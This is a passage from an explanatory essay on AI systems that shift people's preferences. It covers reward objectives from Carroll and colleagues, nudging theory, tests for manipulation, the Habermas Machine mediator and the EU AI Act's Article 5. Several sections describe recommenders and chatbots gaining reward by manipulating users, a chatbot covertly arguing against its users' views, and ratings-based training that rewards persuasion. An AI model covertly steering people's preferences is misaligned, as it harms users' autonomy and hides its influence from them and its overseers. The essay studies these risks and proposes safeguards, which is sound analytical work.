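|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings of each step by the preferences held at that step | It pays to create preferences that produce high ratings |
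| Final reward | Ratings of all steps by the preferences held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Ratings of all steps by the preferences held at the start | People cannot change their minds, and may still be pushed into a life they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings of each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing | The system gets no credit for helping people develop better preferences |
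| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only using policies that leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The rating of the present step alone | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Ratings of all steps by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody must choose the set, and serving it can still change people |
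| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | No total; the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Real-time reward is attractive because the person living through a moment seems best placed to rate it. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks over a long period approximate this kind of reward. But real-time reward adds up ratings that a person gives in different states of mind as though they were on one scale, which can lead the system to do something the person never wants.

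Suppose a music app user rates ordinary playlists at 5 and relentlessly cheerful ones at 0. A cheerful playlist puts them in a mood in which they rate ordinary playlists at 25 and cheerful ones at 20, and the mood lasts until an ordinary playlist ends it. In either mood, they prefer ordinary playlists. Yet the ratings for ten ordinary playlists total only 50, while those for nine cheerful ones followed by an ordinary one total 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

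The case for final reward is that people often judge better in hindsight. But it also gives a system an incentive to change the person who will later do the judging. The system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, since he would rate that step at 100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot on human ratings can resemble optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have influenced their judgment.

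Using one privileged set of preferences could avoid both problems if everyone agreed on the right set. But the ratings don't show which set is right, as with the child who comes to love the piano. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is too tired to want her AI trainer's nudges to exercise but would want them once she had more energy. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with energetic Diana in her case and sceptical Bob in his.

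### Loyalty to the original preferences

Using only a person's initial preferences seems to remove any reason to change them. This protects Bob if he starts using the system before he believes in conspiracy theories. If he starts afterwards, the system will keep showing him theories and, if he loses interest, persuade him to believe them again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences every month might not help, because he would ask for more theories each time.

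Lock-in can also make a system prevent harmless experiments. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a player can carry plates or onions, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who starts out caring only about plates would care about both equally after delivering one onion. A robot partner that optimizes for the player's original preferences has a reason to block that delivery, even when the delivery would raise the team's score.

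A system that serves people's initial preferences may have to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing to pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Suppose he now rates a year as a poet at 10 and a year without poetry at 0, but once he became a poet he would hate it and rate each further year at −10. Over five years, persuading him and keeping him at it scores 50 by his initial preferences. By the preferences he holds in each year, it scores 10 for the first year and −10 for each of the other four, a total of −30.

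Someone could defend the assistant, since Derek never expected poetry to make him happy. The assistant is harder to defend in the fifth year, when Derek wants to stop and it is still urging him on.

The natural shifts objective would solve the problem of lock-in if people reliably changed for the better when left alone. It doesn't help Derek. He would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. It is also a poor objective for a teacher, because a music tutor would have to judge lessons by the tastes the pupil would have had without them.

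The unanimity rule allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. Formally, a policy π is acceptable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the policy's expected total rating by the preferences in θ, and a reachable θ is one that some policy could bring about. Among acceptable policies, the system chooses one that no other acceptable policy beats by some set of preferences without losing by another. Taylor, for example, cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. A system could encourage either career, because undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. For Bob, Diana and Derek, however, the rule permits only doing nothing. A single set of preferences that somebody might conceivably come to have is enough to veto a policy that all the others favour.

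### How far ahead the system plans

Designers could instead leave the ratings alone and limit how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues prove that long-range planning makes influence hard to avoid under real-time reward. They assume that a person starts with one set of preferences, that some action would permanently replace it with another, and that nothing happens by chance. Let *r*_old be the highest average rating per step that the system can earn in the long run without making the change, and *r*_new an average it can earn after making it. If

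*r*_new − *r*_old > ε for some ε > 0,

then there is an influence incentive once the system plans far enough ahead.

The proof relies on a one-off loss becoming negligible when spread over enough steps. If changing somebody means losing 1,000 points once but raises every later rating by 1, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is much the same.

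A short horizon can be worse, though. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site rates ordinary stories at 5 and a clickbait story at 8, but loses trust after reading clickbait and rates everything that follows at 1. A site that maximizes only the next rating chooses clickbait. Over three stories, starting with clickbait totals 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while three ordinary stories total 15. Saving the clickbait until last totals 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, so a longer plan postpones the problem without fully removing it.

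YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon can also let a system find strategies that take time, such as building an addictive habit. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is worthwhile only if the system plans for between 6 and 15 steps, so lengthening the horizon can first create the incentive to influence and then remove it.

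It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, each for its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session, if the firm keeps retraining it on the results of its own recommendations and its predictions are accurate enough.

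### Weighing earlier and later selves

Governments face a similar choice when they nudge people, which means changing how they present options without removing any. A canteen might list healthy food first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed to judge a nudge by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". They ask what people would say afterwards if they had all the relevant information, had enough time to think and made no reasoning errors. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) separates nudges that help people act on clear existing preferences from those that help them with self-control. In both cases, it is fairly clear what the person was trying to do.

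The test works less well when a choice changes what people value. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think other measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, if the two lives can be compared.

A later judgment can be a bad guide even when it is clear. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Once she had the child, she would love that particular child and be glad she had not waited, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

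An obvious fix is to require that the person approve of the change both before and after it. Pettigrew tests this idea on two imaginary people considering adoption. The numbers show how much each person values life with and without an adopted child, before and after adopting.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
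| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent would object to a nudge towards adoption beforehand and approve of it later. The unhappy parent would approve both times, and would mildly regret remaining child-free. Yet adopting would lower the value this person places on their life from 120 to 12. Carroll and colleagues' unanimity rule would also approve of the nudge, because every version of this person ranks parenthood higher. So although the rule can be too cautious, it can also allow a change that makes somebody value their life far less, because it never compares how highly different selves rate their lives.

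Pettigrew proposes making that comparison by taking a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves value each possible life. The person chooses on behalf of all these selves, much as a government chooses for its citizens. If the present self has a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼, parenthood is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 to the happy parent, compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent it is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120. On this view, a nudge is legitimate if the option it promotes has the higher weighted average both before and after the nudge. The government may therefore nudge the happy parent to adopt but not the unhappy one.

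But strong new preferences can dominate the average. The happy parent's future self needs a weight of only about 3 per cent for the average to favour the change. If Bob values life as a believer at −100 now and would value it at 100 later, against 10 for carrying on as he is, his future self needs a weight above 55 per cent. If a planner could make him passionate enough to value it at 1,000, any weight above 10 per cent would be enough. The council that made households keen on paving could likewise strengthen their new preference until it dominated the average.

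On Pettigrew's account, people owe nothing to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, and they may give less weight to one they barely recognise. This offers some protection against manipulation, but a planner could get around it by first making Bob more tolerant of conspiracy theorists and then turning him into one.

The weights are also hard to determine and may not exist. Whether to nudge a worker to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140 depends on how much weight the worker gives to their retired self, and many people have never thought about that. Carroll and colleagues add that if people set new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans.

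The disagreement with the unanimity rule is partly about whether ratings by different selves can be compared. Comparing them explains what is wrong with nudging the unhappy parent, but it also favours the relentlessly cheerful playlists, which the listener doesn't want in any mood.

### Improvements one step at a time

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who wrote about changing tastes from 1971 onwards, looked for a standard that needs no weights. In his later work, he calls preferences adaptive if, whenever somebody who has x would rather have y, they still prefer y to x once they have y. This meaning is wider than the one that fits Aesop's fox, because it also covers a household that wanted a garden, got one and is glad to have it.

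Derek's preferences are not adaptive. He wants to be a poet until he becomes one, and then he wants to stop. He could switch back and forth forever, improving his life each time by the preferences he has at that moment, yet keep returning to where he started. Von Weizsäcker showed that, under some further technical conditions, adaptive preferences rule out such cycles. A planner can then count y as an improvement on x if a series of steps leads from x to y and the person welcomes each step when it comes.

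The standard gives little guidance about people who prefer whatever they already have. If Bob wants to stay sceptical when he is sceptical and to keep believing when he believes, neither state counts as an improvement on the other unless he would welcome intermediate steps between them. This favours whoever acts first. Once the council has persuaded households to prefer paving, giving them the gardens they used to want no longer counts as an improvement.

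A series of small changes can also lead to a result the person would have rejected at the start. Bob might enjoy a documentary about a real government cover-up, then one about a doubtful case, and so on until he believed almost anything. Carroll and colleagues note that Elster examined the limits of von Weizsäcker's early approach, particularly the risk of paternalism and the question of whose standpoint should count.

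### Newer proposals

*Constructive Alignment* extends the changing-reward model by tracking beliefs separately from preferences, and divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. The paper criticises the unanimity rule because doing nothing always satisfies it, so a system following it would probably often do nothing. It argues that AI systems will influence people anyway and that designers should set limits on how they do so.

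Its proposal is to maximise an estimate of a person's well-being within several such limits. One concerns what the paper calls reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's final set of preferences, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Taken alone, this limit would permit converting Bob, who would look back with pleasure. Another limit restricts conflict between the layers. Somebody who works long hours to support their family, and so hardly sees them, could reduce the conflict by working less. They could also reduce it by caring less about their family, and a measure of conflict alone cannot tell these apart. The paper also calls for safeguards against manipulation and distorted beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come from those.

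*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the problem for AI systems trained on people's moral judgments, which can change over time. It suggests that developers should follow a later answer if the person has reached a more considered view, ignore it if the person was paying less attention to the information, and keep asking if the person's view is still forming. To apply this advice, developers would have to know why each answer changed, which they can't learn from two different answers to the same question.

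## How to tell legitimate influence from manipulation

A developer who knew why somebody's answer had changed would still have to decide whether the cause was acceptable. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In one of Ammann's examples, jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and its drugs and psychological pressure make her love it too. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a video app keeps recommending it.

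All three end up with the same harmless preference, so the preference itself cannot explain why Elsa's case seems so much worse than Daniel's. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but she had little control after that. Finley's case is less clear. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the app selected them for profit and may encourage compulsive viewing.

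### Reasons, disclosure and consent

A more familiar test asks whether the influence works through true information and good reasons. This separates a leaflet that invents a plague of garden pests from one that correctly states how many hours of upkeep a garden needs. But true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about recent crashes, which can make flying seem far more dangerous than it is. The test can also be too strict. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets may tell smokers nothing new, yet they do not clearly manipulate anyone.

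Another test is whether people would object to the influence if they knew about it. The chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks fails this test if those users would have objected. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably requires some secrecy. They classify an influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if they don't.

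Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes the case of someone who knows exactly how an app keeps them scrolling, wishes it didn't, and still scrolls until two in the morning. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) hold that an influence can be manipulative even if its target understands how it works. It is also unclear how much an operator would have to disclose, since users may know that a recommender exists without knowing how the firm trained it or what the firm gains from it.

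Consent can make influence legitimate, but it is hard to turn into a general test. A student who asks a recommender to get them interested in mathematics has no complaint if it succeeds. But requiring consent in advance would have ruled out some of the gender-equality teaching in Haryana, since a boy who sees no reason for his sister to go to college might refuse lessons meant to change his mind. Requiring only approval afterwards would permit the lessons, but it would also permit the conspiracy theories that turned Bob into a contented believer. Requiring both would protect Bob, but the boy could again refuse the lessons.

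Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users what they want. For example, Facebook might ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. But a firm that sells advertising earns more when users stay longer, so it has a reason not to ask, or to ignore a low answer such as ten minutes a day.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think the missing information is what people want to want, which they call meta-preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that introduced this person to good mushroom dishes would be changing a preference in a way they welcome, while one designed to leave preferences alone would leave them disliking mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders warn users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications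 warn viewers about content.

People also care how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these concerns "preference-change preferences". A man might be happy to lose his taste for meat by reading about farming but object to losing it through hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues argue that even the idea of an informed preference depends on meta-preferences. Somebody has to decide that calm reflection reveals what people really want, but some people feel their truest wishes emerge when they are emotional.

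This test goes wrong when the meta-preference is itself the problem. Somebody whose strict upbringing has made them ashamed of dancing may wish they did not enjoy it. The test would then approve of a feed that permanently stopped them from enjoying it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but this requires a way to compare the two.

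A planner can also shape meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change these first and then change the user's preferences with the user's permission. The council could spend a year praising residents who have outgrown the desire for a garden, and then offer its leaflets only to people who want to be like them. Meta-preferences are probably harder to shift, though Ashton and Franklin don't say how much harder. A new burger restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Asking people what they want their meta-preferences to be wouldn't solve the problem, because the planner could influence those wants too.

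### Reversibility and self-interest

Ammann emphasizes being able to stop or turn back, which suggests testing whether people can undo the change. Elsa's cult fails this test, but so does teaching children to read, which they cannot undo and hardly anybody regrets. Influence that wears off can also have permanent results. A voter misled by a chatbot the day before an election may have recovered a month later, but the vote will already have been counted.

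Another test is whether the direction of the influence depends on what suits the influencer. The council prints leaflets about upkeep because a garden costs it 8. If a grant cut that cost to 1 and the council switched to leaflets about the joys of gardening, its advice would depend on its budget. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide whether gardens are good for people. But it counts against a plant nursery that gives honest advice to customers who know it is selling plants. It also fails to flag a cult leader who sincerely believes that jazz saves souls and would recruit Elsa even at a loss.

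For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues divide the question of self-interest into incentive and intent. An incentive to influence people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system might never learn to act on it, and an untrained system might manipulate somebody by accident. They say a system has intent if it can reasonably be described as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Researchers could test for intent by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence.

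The paper's other two criteria are covertness and harm. Harm is a difficult criterion because some influence bypasses people's judgment but does good. When a country registers everybody as an organ donor unless they opt out, registrations rise a lot, mostly because people don't bother to change the default. Measuring harm also requires a baseline, which for a social media feed could be random posts, the newest posts first, a rival's app or no app. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a tutoring program would be manipulating its pupils by choosing exercises that help them.

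Carroll and colleagues conclude that no definition of manipulation is generally accepted. The tests are still useful in combination because they fail in different cases. For example, a leaflet can be entirely true and still deserve suspicion if its publisher would have given the opposite advice under a different budget.

### Deliberation that makes voting easier

Public deliberation seems to pass most of these tests, because people hear several sides, question experts and make up their own minds. But deliberation also changes preferences in a way that makes them easier for a planner to combine.

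Suppose the council asks 100 households whether to plant none, half or all of an empty plot.

| Households | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | none, half, all | none, half, all |
| 33 | half, all, none | half, all, none |
| 33 | all, none, half | all, half, none |

Before the discussion, majorities prefer none to half, half to all, and all to none. This is a voting cycle, in which every option loses to another. After the discussion, half beats none by 66 to 34 and all by 67 to 33. Nobody's first choice has changed, but the people who most want a full garden now see half a garden as closer to that than no garden.

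The rankings are now single-peaked, which means the options can be placed on one line so that everybody likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Single-peaked rankings rule out cycles. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close groups came to this condition by finding the largest share of members whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, discussion raises this share from 67 per cent to 100.

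The data came from nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, including electricity in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people receive balanced briefing papers, then spend a weekend in moderated discussion and question competing experts. They rank the options before and after. The share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, and did not rise overall on the three most prominent ones. The largest increase, from 52 to 80 per cent, was on whether towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue.

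Learning seems to have contributed. On the issues where the researchers could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 percentage points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 among the rest. People mostly came to agree on what the disagreement was about, while agreement on first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues.

Discussion did not remove a cycle on any of the 13 issues, because each already had an option that no other option could beat in a majority vote. Simulations by List and colleagues show that cycles become less likely as more people's rankings fit one line, so deliberation offers protection against cycles.

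Deliberation changed which option won on eight of the 13 issues. In the Australian poll on replacing the Queen as head of state, the number of people whose first choice was a directly elected president fell from 170 to 67, while the number who preferred a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209. Changes this large make the organisers' choices important, even if every participant consents and hears only true statements. If a council asks only how much of a plot to plant, for example, it leaves out anybody who wanted a playground there. A planner with a stake in the result could gain a lot by choosing which question people come to disagree about.

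### An AI mediator

AI could make deliberation much less expensive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain that tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted possible group statements and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election to choose a statement, and revised it after the members criticised it.

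Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, even though the mediators could earn a bonus for winning. People's own positions also moved closer together. Within groups, the gap between the shares on each side of an issue widened by about 8 percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds that human mediators won, so the cause may be mediation in general.

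Reassuringly, the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 per cent, though minorities averaged only 29 per cent of each group. The researchers also found no sign that slanted statements explained which way people moved. But views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The system does not check facts, so it could help a misinformed group agree on a mistake. The shifts could also matter politically. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

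Much of the later criticism concerns the system's goal of writing statements that the group will approve of. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. Tessler and colleagues had pointed out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is a good defence of the statements, but it does not explain why convergence in people's own opinions should count as a success. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas, after whom the system is named, also objected, saying the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

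Disclosure is another weak point. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, whose argument MINT Lab's *Letter in Science* (2025) summarises, suspect that people trusted the algorithm partly because they misunderstood how it worked and thought it more objective than it was. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* raises a fairness problem. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and the simulated election would then count votes those people would not have cast.

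The system has little to gain from changing its users' views, because it predicts their rankings from opinions they have already written down. Training could still reward persuasion, as it can with chatbots trained on ratings, because a statement that won its readers over could score well. A government that rewarded a mediator for agreement at the end of the discussion would create a much stronger incentive to produce agreement.

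### Safeguards and their costs

Since no test settles every case, it makes sense to limit what a planner can gain from influence. The simplest safeguard is to record what people want before the planner acts and score the planner on that record. This removes the gain from leaflets, but records go out of date. If a fifth of the 70 households change their minds for reasons of their own and the council assigns its 26 gardens by lot, about five will go to people who no longer want one. That wastes 40 of its 210. People's answers also need to be secret, or some will hide their views, and they need to be collected before the planner has influenced them.

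A body with no stake in the result could do the measuring. It could prevent the show of hands, the surveys timed to follow a persuasive conversation and the questions written to get a particular answer. If it charged 20, the council could afford 23 gardens instead of 26. But it would still find that households persuaded by the leaflets were sincerely content. Even a neutral body influences people's answers somewhat by how it words the question. *Constructive Alignment* cites the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

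Outsiders also need access to a platform's systems to measure manipulation. Carroll and colleagues observe that platforms rarely allow this, since evidence of manipulation would damage their reputation. When they wrote in 2023, Twitter had published parts of its recommendation algorithm but not the model weights that an auditor would most need.

Measuring how much the planner changed people requires leaving a randomly chosen group uninfluenced. If the council sent leaflets to 50 of 100 households, the difference between the two groups in how many wanted gardens would have a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing this to 3 points would take around 1,800 households in each group. A platform with millions of users could easily run a test of that size, but a small town could not. The groups must also stay separate, which is difficult when neighbours talk. If the leaflets contain useful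 facts, the comparison group has to do without them. A national curriculum or a law may affect everyone, which would leave no comparison group.

With such an estimate, a regulator could subtract points for every preference the planner changed. Suppose the penalty is 0.7 points per household, just above the 0.625 at which leaflets stop being worthwhile for the council, and ten households would be grateful to learn how much work a garden takes. Telling one of them costs 3 and now earns the council only 0.3 points, or 0.1 per unit of money, compared with 0.125 for building gardens. So the council stops giving honest advice as well. Ashton and Franklin make this objection to penalties on recommenders, and they would exempt changes that people welcome. But an exemption gives the planner a reason to influence which changes people welcome, and the regulator would have to pay to ask people which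 ones they do.

These drawbacks suggest different safeguards for different planners. A town council can arrange for someone else to run an early secret ballot, while a large platform has little excuse not to keep a comparison group. Penalties are the riskiest option when the estimate is poor, because the planner's score would then depend largely on luck.

### What European law bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, including some kinds of manipulation. An early draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final law, whose bans took effect in February 2025, is broader, but a case must still meet several conditions at once:

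- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

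A chatbot that tricks a pensioner into handing over his savings could meet all the conditions of the main ban, but one that talks 70 households out of wanting gardens probably would not. If it used only true statements about upkeep, it would be hard to call its technique deceptive. The households might also make no decision, because someone who stops wanting a garden can carry on as before. If they did act on the new preference, for example by paving over a flower bed, they might do so with full information and unimpaired judgment.

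The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply to systems that learn to influence people without anyone telling them to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes reading it much as Carroll and colleagues define intent, so that a system could qualify without reasoning like a human. That would help with the first condition but not with the last, which requires harm. A household that is now content with its paving will tell the court that it has suffered none. The court could find harm only by giving weight to what the household used to want, and Article 5 does not specify when it should do so.
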